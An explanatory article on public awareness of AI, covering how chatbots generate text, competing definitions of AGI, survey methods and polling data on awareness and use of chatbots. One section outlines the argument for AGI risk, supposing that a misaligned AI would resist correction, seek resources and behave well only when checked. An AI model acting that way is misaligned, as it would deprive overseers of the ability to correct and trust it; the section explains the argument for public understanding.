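# Public awareness of AI in 2025: what people knew of chatbots and of the risk from AGI

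## Chatbots, AGI and how surveys measure awareness

Public awareness of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people outside the field have heard about AI, how well they understand it, and what they hope or fear it will do. Pollsters, governments and universities have measured this awareness for about a decade, mostly in recent years. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023, over half of which date from 2022 or 2023.

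By 2025 nearly all adults in rich countries had heard of AI, and many used a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It is much less clear how many had heard of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that would match skilled humans across most intellectual tasks, or how many thought it dangerous. Someone can use a chatbot every day without having heard the term AGI, and people who have never used one may have a firm view on whether machines will one day surpass human intelligence.

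### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a trained system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a piece of text, such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

Training begins with an enormous amount of text from websites, books and online forums. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. Given only "Mary", the model calculates how likely various words are to come next. The training software compares the result with the actual next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) to make "had" more probable next time. It repeats this with "Mary had", and so on through the text. Developers call this stage pre-training.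 The model learns facts as a by-product, because encoding who starred in *Titanic* helps it predict the text of an article about the film.

Training leaves the developer with a very large set of numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the company's models keep no copies of the text they were trained on. OpenAI wrote the page partly to explain how it complies with privacy law, so it has an interest in making this claim, but CSET describes the same mechanics and has no product to defend. The model does not look up ready-made answers, though many people think it does.

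When a user types "The capital of Australia is", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Probability | Probability at a lower "temperature" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

The software then draws one word at random in proportion to these numbers. In about 80 runs out of 100 it draws "Canberra", and in about 15 it draws "Sydney". The software adds the word to the text, the model calculates new probabilities for the next word, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If the software drew "Sydney", the rest of the answer will usually continue just as fluently, and the basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against a reference source.

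The right-hand column shows what happens when the developer lowers a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 this means squaring them, which makes the most likely option even more likely. CSET notes that low temperatures suit factual questions, while higher ones give more varied text. The random draw is also why the same question can produce different answers.

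A model that has only been through pre-training makes a poor assistant, because it does not reliably follow instructions and it reproduces the nastier parts of the internet along with the rest. Developers therefore train it further. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* describes these later stages, known as fine-tuning, and calls "predicts the next word" an incomplete description of most LLMs in use. TechRadar's *How does ChatGPT actually know what to say?* explains that human reviewers give feedback on the model's responses, which the developer uses to make useful and appropriate responses more likely. In the Australian example, "a" might have been the start of "a common quiz question", which is a natural continuation on a web page but does not help someone who wants the name of the city. Training on feedback would make that continuation less likely.

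Some chatbots can also search the web. ChatGPT may search in response to what the user asked, or the user can select a search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. The program typically rewrites the request as one or more queries and sends them to a search provider. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes the results. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that the results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. Optional searching complicates any quiz about chatbots, because a respondent who says that chatbots "search the internet" is right about some of their answers and wrong about others.

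### AGI and superintelligence

No official body decides what counts as AGI, and published definitions differ in what they measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and the level of each. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which divides human intelligence into component abilities based on a century of statistical work on test results. The researchers then gave AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, covering abilities such as reading and writing or speed on simple tasks.

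Under a rival definition, AGI is a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems for which nobody designed or trained it, regardless of how much it can already do. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this definition in a long list of proposals. The AI researcher François Chollet is its best-known advocate.

The same machine can meet one definition and fail the other. A system that had absorbed every textbook but needed a million examples to learn a new board game might do well on many of the psychologists' tests and badly on Chollet's criterion. A very fast learner with little stored knowledge would show the reverse pattern. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that claims to have reached AGI cannot be settled until the parties agree on a definition, and applies the well-educated-adult standard as one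 case. The systems evaluated in 2025 failed that standard because their abilities were "jagged", with strong knowledge but serious weaknesses elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories.

Other researchers reject defining AGI by comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not itself general. It also criticises the informal definition used by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", because this leaves out physical skills such as walking. Poll respondents asked "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" are answering a different question depending on whether the pollster has described AGI as passing a set of mental tests, learning new skills quickly or doing any cognitive task, so a percentage quoted without the wording is hard to interpret.

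Superintelligence is more demanding than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition also listed in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. An AI as able as a good accountant, a good chemist and a good novelist would be AGI by most definitions but would still fall well short of superintelligence. Warnings about human extinction mostly concern superintelligence, or a rapid move to it from AGI.

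### The argument for AGI risk

AGI risk is the possibility that AGI or superintelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The best-known argument for taking it seriously owes much to Bostrom and to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In outline it has five premises:

1. Developers will at some point build AI that equals and then far exceeds people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion, programming and scientific research.
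2. They will let such systems act on their own over long periods, with access to computers, money and other people, because a system that only gives advice is less useful.
3. Nobody yet has a dependable way to ensure that a trained system's goals are the ones its developers intended. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.
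4. Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents interference. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction.
5. If that system were much more capable than the people trying to stop it, it could succeed, and the result could be permanent.

In the standard account of the risk from AGI, the machine harms people because they are in the way of its goals. This doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

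All five premises must be true for the conclusion to hold, which helps explain why well-informed people give such different estimates. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Someone who agrees on four of them but gives the remaining one 10% arrives at about 4%. These two people would give a pollster very different answers even though they disagree about only one premise.

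The main objection is aimed at the third and fourth premises. Critics say that the argument takes a tendency to seek power and resist control, which evolution gave to animals, and assumes without good evidence that engineered systems will have it too. They add that engineers make technologies safe by trial and error. Developers will see bad behaviour in weaker systems, where it does limited damage, and will correct it before anyone builds a stronger one. Defenders of the argument reply that fixing visible faults may only teach a capable system to behave well when someone is checking, and that companies racing one another may not wait for a proper fix. A good deal turns on whether the dangerous failures would show up early and in a form that people recognise. (Some critics stop at the first premise and doubt that current methods lead to AGI at all. That is a reason to expect the danger later,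 and it leaves open what would happen if another method worked.)

People could also cause a catastrophe by using a very capable and perfectly obedient AI to build weapons or seize power, which requires neither of the disputed premises. A poll question about whether "AI could cause a catastrophe" covers both this risk and the risk of machines escaping human control, so a worried answer does not show which one the respondent has in mind.

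### Six things a survey can measure

"Awareness of AI" can refer to at least six different results. The wordings in the table are illustrative and do not come from any particular survey.

| What researchers measure | A question that would measure it | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of AI | Have you heard of artificial intelligence? | Whether the person could say what it is |
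| Being able to explain it | In a sentence or two, what is AI? | Whether the person has thought beyond today's products |
| Recognising the term AGI | Before today, had you heard of artificial general intelligence? | Whether the person took it for ordinary AI |
| Thinking AGI possible | Will AI ever match people at most intellectual tasks? | Whether the person would welcome it |
| Seeing AGI as a danger | How likely is it that such an AI would cause a catastrophe? | Whether the thought had occurred to the person before |
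| Ranking that danger above other concerns | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Whether the person would do anything about it |

People can reach a later step in the list without passing an earlier one. A retired teacher who has seen a few films about rogue computers may fear machines that outwit their makers but not recognize the term AGI. If a pollster supplies a definition, a respondent can call AGI possible thirty seconds after first hearing of it. A programmer who can explain an LLM in detail may regard AGI as a fantasy. Fear of AGI can therefore be widespread even when few people know the term.

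Most surveys measure self-reported awareness, meaning what respondents say they have heard or know, without checking it. A question from Britain's Office for National Statistics shows this format at its most useful because it separates having heard of AI from being able to explain it. In May 2023, Dreksler and colleagues report, 9% of respondents said they had never heard of AI, 19% had heard of it but could not explain it, 53% said they could explain it partially and 19% in detail. Respondents still assessed their own knowledge, however. In an earlier British survey, from 2019 or before, researchers asked people to define AI and judged the answers. They found that 42% gave a plausible definition and a quarter thought AI simply meant robots. The gap between the 72% who said they could explain AI at least partially and the 42% who gave a plausible definition is in the expected direction, but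 it is only suggestive because the surveys used different samples and fell on either side of ChatGPT's release.

People also overclaim, saying they know things they have never heard of. The polling company Ipsos regularly adds a made-up political candidate to its polls. In 2022, 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this person and another 6% "a fair amount". The same could easily happen with AGI, which differs from the very familiar "AI" by one letter. Suppose 40% of a sample say they know the term, and people who have never met it claim to know it at the 12% rate Ipsos found. If k is the true share, then k + 0.12 × (1 − k) = 0.40, so k is about 32%. The real rate of overclaiming for AGI could be higher or lower. Researchers could estimate it by including an invented technical term in the same list.

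Giving people an easy way to say "I don't know" also helps, because respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the survey questions in their database offered that option.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

Each survey percentage depends on who was in the sample. Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as the postal service's file of home addresses in the United States. Many pollsters recruit a standing panel this way and then survey its members online. Opt-in panels are made up of people who signed up to take surveys, often through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. Opt-in samples are cheaper and quicker than probability samples. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had information on sampling, 18% used probability samples,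 and 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments.

Pollsters usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. If graduates make up 40% of adults but 60% of a sample, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.67 of a person (40 divided by 60) and everyone else as 1.5 (60 divided by 40). If half of the graduates and a fifth of the others have heard of AGI, the raw figure is 38% and the weighted figure is 32%. The six-point difference is due to the excess of graduates in the sample. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster has measured and knows for the population as a whole. People who join survey panels probably spend more time online than others of the same age and education. If so, they are also more likely to have come across ChatGPT, and weighting by age and education will not remove the difference.

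Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measured how much the sampling method affects accuracy. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 American adults in all, and weighted all six the same way. It compared the results with 28 figures from official sources, such as election records and government surveys. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

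Pew runs its own probability panel, so it had an interest in the comparison, but one of its findings counted against such panels. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. People who join a panel and stay on it are more engaged in public life than average. They may well follow AI news more closely too, in which case even good surveys will somewhat overstate awareness of AI.

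Much of the opt-in error came from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who click through a survey for the reward and tend to answer yes to everything. They distort results most when few people would truthfully say yes. A poll in December 2023 suggested that a fifth of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies it as an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov. When Pew put the same question to its own panel a month later, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. In another Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The same analysis notes that opt-in polls can do about as well as traditional ones at forecasting elections, where both answers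 are common. Opt-in figures need the most suspicion when they describe small groups, such as people who say they know a great deal about AGI or who are certain that AI will end humanity.

The margin of error reported with most polls covers none of this. It measures only the chance variation in drawing a random sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. For a result of 50%, that is about 3 points either way among 1,000 people and about 7 in a subgroup of 200, so a difference of a few points between young and old respondents often means nothing. Opt-in pollsters commonly report a margin of error too. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, has called that practice misleading, in a passage the pollster Gary Langer presented at its conference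 (Langer 2026).

### Prompted and open questions

A prompted question, such as "How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction?", names the risk and asks for a reaction. An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets respondents answer in their own words. The two can produce very different results from the same people. Dreksler and colleagues summarise one view in political science, that people seldom have finished opinions and instead answer pollsters by averaging over whatever considerations they have in mind at the time. A prompted question puts one of those considerations in their minds. It is useful for showing how people react to the idea of extinction, but it cannot show whether they had ever thought of it before.

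The wording of a question also affects the result. When people are unsure, they tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them, so an agree-or-disagree format inflates support for almost any claim. Selective reporting can distort the picture as much as wording does. In one survey by the Office for National Statistics, 43% of British adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Reporting only the last two figures would omit the largest group and could make the public seem mostly pessimistic. Dreksler and colleagues concluded in January 2025 that the polls they had reviewed were "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about AI risks.

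Open questions err in the opposite direction, because most people type only a few words about the first thing that occurs to them, usually something close to home such as jobs or fraud. Someone who also worries about losing control of AI may never mention it. Researchers then have to sort the replies into categories, and a reply like "it's going to take over" could refer to employment, daily life or the human race. Open questions do measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it against others. As a compromise, pollsters sometimes ask respondents to rank a fixed list of issues. The answers are easy to count, but AGI can appear in the results only if the pollster put it on the list.

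## How many people say they have heard of AI and use chatbots

### Having heard of AI

Pew has asked its American panel how much it has heard about AI every year since 2022. Until 2026, it first told respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked, "How much have you heard or read about AI?" In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 26% answered "a lot" and 15% "nothing at all". *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported shares of 47% and 5% from a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. So 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, and about half of them had heard only a little.

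The figures have barely moved since then. In February 2026, 48% of 5,119 adults said they had heard a lot about AI and 3% said they had heard nothing, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew had dropped the definition from the question by then, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable, but the one-point difference is within the margin of error. Because so few people have heard nothing, almost all further change would have to be between "a lot" and "a little", and that split depends on what each person regards as a lot.

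The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) uses Pew's older question with more answer options. In July 2025, 44% of its 1,009 American respondents had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI, close to Pew's 47%. The share who had heard nothing more than doubled in eight months, to 7%, which the researchers interpret as a small group disengaging from the subject. This is hard to believe, because people who have heard of AI do not stop having heard of it, and Pew's equivalent figure fell slightly over roughly the same period. The tracker uses an opt-in panel, so a change in who answered is a more likely cause.

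Awareness varies much more across the world. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 34% of people had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. Each median is the result for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, so India and Hungary count equally despite their different populations. The three medians can come from different countries, which is one reason they don't add up to 100%.

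The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya. National wealth explains some of the variation, since output per person is about $86,000 a year in the United States and about $2,200 in Kenya. It explains less of the gap between France, at 52%, and Spain, at 30%. In India and Kenya, fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI, so the finding of near-universal awareness applies only to richer countries.

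A British government survey offered much the same answers as the Office for National Statistics had in May 2023. Ipsos asked 1,189 UK adults from a probability panel: "Have you ever heard of the term Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports that 97% had heard of it. Only 17% said they could explain it in detail, while 63% could explain it partially and 17% not at all. The government published these results in January 2026, but Ipsos collected them between 29 February and 7 March 2024, so they don't show what people knew in 2026.

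Between May 2023 and this survey, the share who had never heard of AI fell by 6 points, and the share who said they could partially explain it rose by 10. The share who said they could explain it in detail barely changed, going from 19% to 17%. The comparison is rough because the surveys came from different organisations and used different samples. If it holds, a year of intense publicity made many more Britons feel they had some idea of what AI is, but hardly any more feel they understood it well.

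### Age, education and sex

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 62% of Americans under 30 said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. This gap had grown from 14 points in 2022 to 30. The share was 60% among people with a postgraduate degree and 38% among those with a high school education or less. It was 53% among men and 41% among women.

The same groups tend to be more aware of AI in other countries, and some of the gaps are larger. In Japan, 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, against 39% of those aged 50 and over. In Hungary, 49% of men and 27% of women had, though men were ahead in only about half of the 25 countries. In all 25, people who used the internet more were more likely to have heard a lot. In Poland, 68% of people who are online almost constantly had, compared with 26% of everyone else. This supports the suspicion that opt-in online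 panels overstate awareness.

### How much people feel they know

Quinnipiac University (2026) has a question that takes awareness for granted. It begins "You have probably heard of Artificial Intelligence", describes AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks such as creating text and images, and continues, "How much do you feel you know about AI". The results for American adults were:

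| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 12% | 14% |
| A good amount | 35% | 31% |
| Just some | 34% | 34% |
| Hardly anything | 17% | 19% |

The combined share giving the top two answers fell from 47% to 45%, so self-rated knowledge changed little. Over the same eleven months, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share who said they never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, though part of that fall may be because Quinnipiac changed some of the other activities on its list. Self-rated knowledge may not have risen with use because the new users had mostly known little to begin with, or because people came to think there was more to know as AI products multiplied. The published totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

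In the Quinnipiac and British surveys, between 12% and 19% of people chose the top answer when it was demanding, such as knowing "a great deal" about AI or being able to explain it in detail. That is far below the 47% of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI.

### Does everyone know ChatGPT?

Two surveys from 2024 and 2025 seem to contradict each other about how many people have heard of chatbots. Researchers at the University of South Carolina describe recognition of ChatGPT's name among Americans as "near universal", but NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that only 61% of UK adults had heard of "LLMs, such as ChatGPT". NatCen surveyed 3,513 people from a probability panel for two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in October and November 2024, about eight months before the American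 survey.

In the South Carolina sample, 13% had not heard of ChatGPT, so "near universal" is generous. The sample was also opt-in. (The methods section describes it as a "probability sample" in one place, but the respondents came from a Qualtrics panel, and another passage includes the caveat that people opt in to such panels.) In February and March 2025, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 164* (2025) put almost the same question to 5,123 people from a probability panel, describing ChatGPT as a "program" instead of a "tool", and 20% had heard nothing about it.

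| Survey | Sample | What respondents had to recognise | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2024 | US, probability | ChatGPT | 66% |
| NatCen, October–November 2024 | UK, probability | LLMs, such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Pew Research Center, February–March 2025 | US, probability | ChatGPT | 79% |
| University of South Carolina, July 2025 | US, opt-in | ChatGPT | 87% |

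Awareness of ChatGPT in the United States was rising by about a point a month, so the date of each survey matters. A straight line between Pew's two results gives about 75% for early November 2024, when NatCen was collecting its answers. Comparing probability samples at the same date gives a gap of about 14 points between the countries, rather than the nearly 40 suggested by the headlines.

Wording probably explains much of the remaining gap. In late 2024, 40% of UK adults said they had used an LLM, while 34% of Americans said a few months later that they had used ChatGPT. It would be odd if the British used chatbots at least as much as Americans but were much less likely to have heard of them. About two-thirds of the Britons who had heard of LLMs had used one (40 divided by 61), compared with 43% of the Americans who had heard of ChatGPT (34 divided by 79). We would expect this pattern if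 the term "LLMs" led people who only vaguely remembered ChatGPT from the news to answer no, so that mostly users answered yes. NatCen's respondents readily said they had heard of other uses of AI, including driverless cars (93%) and facial recognition in policing (90%). But neither survey asked the same question in both countries, so some of the 14 points may be a real national difference.

### Using a chatbot

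Use has grown faster than awareness since 2025. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT was 18% in July 2023, 23% in February 2024 and 34% in early 2025, and 44% said in February 2026 that they used it. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts use of any chatbot at 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. Pew changed this question too. It previously asked only respondents who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, so the 2024 figure includes people who had tried one once and given up. The 2026 figure counts people who say they "ever use" one. Some lapsed users would presumably say no to that, so the true growth may be a little larger than 16 points.

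About a quarter of American adults now use a chatbot every day. The figures below are from Gottfried and colleagues, for February 2026.

| Group | Heard a lot about AI | Heard nothing about chatbots | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48% | 13% | 49% |
| Men | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 15% | 47% |
| Aged 18–29 | 61% | 5% | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 52% | 7% | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 43% | 11% | 42% |
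| Aged 65 and over | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| Lower income | 44% | 20% | 41% |
| Upper income | 60% | 4% | 66% |

Only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had heard nothing about AI, but 30% had heard nothing about chatbots, so "AI" must mean something other than chatbots to many of them. Women now use chatbots almost as much as men, after trailing by 11 points in 2024, but they are still 14 points less likely to say they have heard a lot about AI. Either women hear less about AI, or men are more willing to describe the same exposure as "a lot". Chatbot use varies with education even more than awareness does. In early 2025, 52% of Americans with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with a high school education or less, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*.

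About 38% of American adults have heard of chatbots but do not use them, assuming that everyone who uses one has heard of them. Among all non-users, six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason.

The highest recent figure for Britain is also the least reliable. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, a report from the Oxford Internet Institute, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that 92.7% of 2,002 adults had used an LLM. They recruited respondents in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region. But 58.9% of the sample had a degree, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. They warn that their overall rate is unlikely to represent the UK, and cite a 2026 study by Ipsos for the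 BBC that found a rate of 58%.

Weighting by education could not have fixed this. Even if all of the 7.3% who did not report using an LLM lacked a degree, they would make up only about 18% of the people without degrees in the sample (7.3 divided by 41.1). The other 82% would still be users, so giving people without degrees more weight could not bring the total below 82%. People on Prolific evidently differ from other Britons with the same education. The 58% is a better guide, and it is well above the 40% that NatCen found in late 2024.

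### What people cannot report about themselves

Any figure for "using AI" depends on whether people recognise AI when they use it. In the British skills survey, 73% had used AI in the past month, but the list they chose from included predictive text, which 72% had used. Only 35% had used a chatbot. A month earlier, Pew had asked Americans how often they thought they interacted with AI, without giving them such a list, and half said less than several times a week. Some of them probably used predictive text without counting it as AI. Even in February 2026, 10% of Americans were not sure whether they had ever read one of the AI summaries that appear above search results.

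The answer "nothing at all" is not fully reliable either. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 127 respondents said they had heard or read nothing about AI, but about half of them still gave a view on how it would affect society over the next 20 years. The group is small, with a margin of error of 10 points, but some of these people seem either to have heard more than they said or to have been willing to judge something they had never heard of.

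Probability panels also have a weakness, since most people decline to join. For Pew's February 2026 survey, 12% of those invited had answered the original recruitment survey, 74% of these had agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the active members whom Pew approached responded. The overall response rate was therefore about 3%. Pew weights the answers by age, education, voting, frequency of internet use and other factors, which should remove much of the bias, but its figure of 96% for people who had heard of AI may still be slightly too high.

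People who have heard "a lot about AI" could have heard about very different things. Fewer than a third of Americans think first of chatbots when they hear the term "AI". People may also have heard about faked pictures, job losses or robots in films. None of these awareness questions mentioned AGI.

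## Tests of how well people understand chatbots

Self-ratings cannot show whether chatbot users know what the software does with their questions. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research included a short multiple-choice quiz in a survey of 2,301 American adults. Their analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but they published the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the quiz in a post on his blog, *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

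### The Searchlight and Tavern quiz

About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. Their answers were as follows.

| Subject of the question | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What chatbots do | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How AI learns to write | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
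| What happens when you ask a tool like ChatGPT a question | It guesses which words come next from learned patterns: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; it follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a human writes each answer: 6% |
| What "hallucination" means | The AI makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Most people knew what chatbots are for, but far fewer knew how they work. Two-thirds of respondents (45% plus 21%) wrongly chose an explanation in which the answer exists before anyone asks the question.

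Some of the correct answers were surely guesses, since 28% is barely above the 25% that random picks among four options would produce. The four shares add up to 100%, so either the quiz had no "don't know" option or hardly anyone chose it. But respondents can't all have been guessing blindly, because 45% chose the database and only 6% chose the human writer. Many seem to have had a hunch, most often that chatbots look up their answers.

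The first question allows a rough check for careless answers. Its three wrong answers drew 5%, 5% and 4% of respondents, the even spread that random clicking would produce. If all 14% were clicking at random, then nearly 5% more did the same and hit the right answer by luck, making about 19% of the sample. If the same people also clicked at random on the ChatGPT question, removing them raises the database answer from 45% to about 50%, leaves the next-word answer at about 29%, and cuts belief in a human writer from 6% to under 2%. Some of the 14% may have been honestly mistaken, so 19% is an upper estimate. The main result therefore does not seem to depend on careless answers, although the figure for human writers may.

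### Who did better

Regular users did no better than anyone else on the ChatGPT question. Mishra found that 27% of them chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database. On hallucination, non-users came out slightly ahead of users, by 52% to 49%. He calls this surprising, but it may be nothing. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any part of it. (A simple random sample of 2,301 people would have a margin of about 2 points. The higher figure probably reflects heavy weighting, which left the survey about as precise as a random sample of 940.)

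Frequent users and college graduates were more likely to know that AI learns from large amounts of text. Generation Z did best on this question, while older people tended to think that programmers had written rules for the AI to follow. Graduates also did better on hallucination than people without degrees, and white-collar workers did better than blue-collar and service workers. People may have learned about training from the news, which has covered AI companies' use of books and articles at length, since using a chatbot doesn't show where its answers come from.

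*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced a longer test called AICOS, found a similar effect of education. The 264 people with degrees scored 31.0 on average, and the 250 without degrees scored 26.9. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, and education accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores, so many people without degrees outscored many graduates. Scores were almost uncorrelated with age (the correlation was 0.01). This fits poorly with the age pattern in the American quiz, but that pattern concerned a single question, and an overall score can hide such differences.

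In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), chatbot users rated their own knowledge of language technology 0.93 standard deviations higher than non-users rated theirs. About half of these users had no training in the subject. They may really have known more than the non-users, since the survey did not test anyone's knowledge. But if American users are equally confident, they know less than they think about what happens when they press "enter". *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that self-reported and objective measures are misaligned.

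### How wrong is "it looks up the answer"?

The database answer is somewhat reasonable, because many chatbots can search the web. Anyone who has seen ChatGPT list its sources has, in a sense, watched it look something up. In February 2026, 86% of American chatbot users said they used chatbots to search for information, and 60% of all American adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

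The products also blur the line between a chatbot and a search engine. Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026) asked people who had used Google's Gemini in the past week how they had used it. Only 39% said they had gone to its website or app and typed a question into a chat. Another possible answer was seeing an AI-generated summary at the top of an ordinary Google search.

Strictly, though, the next-word option is correct even when a chatbot searches, because the model still predicts its reply word by word. If "database" means any large store of information, the lookup option describes the first half of a search-assisted reply. None of the four options mentioned searching, so a respondent thinking of such replies had nothing better to choose. The word "guessing" may also have put off people who find chatbots usually right.

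Web search makes the database answer partly defensible, but it doesn't explain why so many people chose it. If people had chosen it because they had watched chatbots search, regular users should have chosen it more often than others, but 44% of them did, compared with about 45% of the rest of the sample. Experience might have pushed some users towards the database and others towards the correct answer, but then regular users should have answered correctly more often, and they did not. People with little experience of chatbots are just as likely to think that chatbots look up answers, and they probably carry that idea over from search engines. Pollsters could distinguish people who have web search in mind from those who think chatbots look up stored answers by offering both "searches the web and writes an answer" and "retrieves a stored answer" as options.

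### Does the lookup picture lead to trust?

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but his post does not report whether people who chose the database answer trusted chatbots more. It compares answers by use, age and education.

Other evidence suggests that most people expect generative AI to make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 American adults in May 2025 how often it does so. 70% said at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave similar answers. Majorities also said that generative AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong and makes up things that do not exist.

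This is hard to reconcile with Mishra's claim that half the public does not know AI can make things up. He bases the claim on the 51% who answered the hallucination question correctly, but that question tested whether people knew the term. Someone who has noticed ChatGPT making up a book may still not know that this is called a hallucination.

The 70% is probably somewhat too high. Respondents first read a definition of generative AI as creating content from patterns in existing data, a hint that the Searchlight respondents didn't get. Asking how often something makes mistakes also suggests that it makes some. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells generative AI, and they conclude that companies need not keep reminding regular users that it can be wrong. That conclusion suits Google and depends on awareness being high.

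When people in the study were asked whether they check the results, 75% of the 890 who gave a relevant answer said they did at least sometimes, and 24% said rarely or never. Believing that a chatbot looks things up encourages trust only in people who think its sources are good. One person who did not check trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", which is the reasoning Mishra fears. Another respondent called AI "notoriously inaccurate" because it gets information from Reddit and other forums.

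British results also count against a simple link. In Enock and Margetts' survey of December 2025, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat for accurate information on subjects such as health and elections, but on most topics they trusted online search more. People who saw a chatbot as just another search engine would presumably trust both about equally. Graduates were overrepresented in the sample, but this matters less here because the same people rated both sources.

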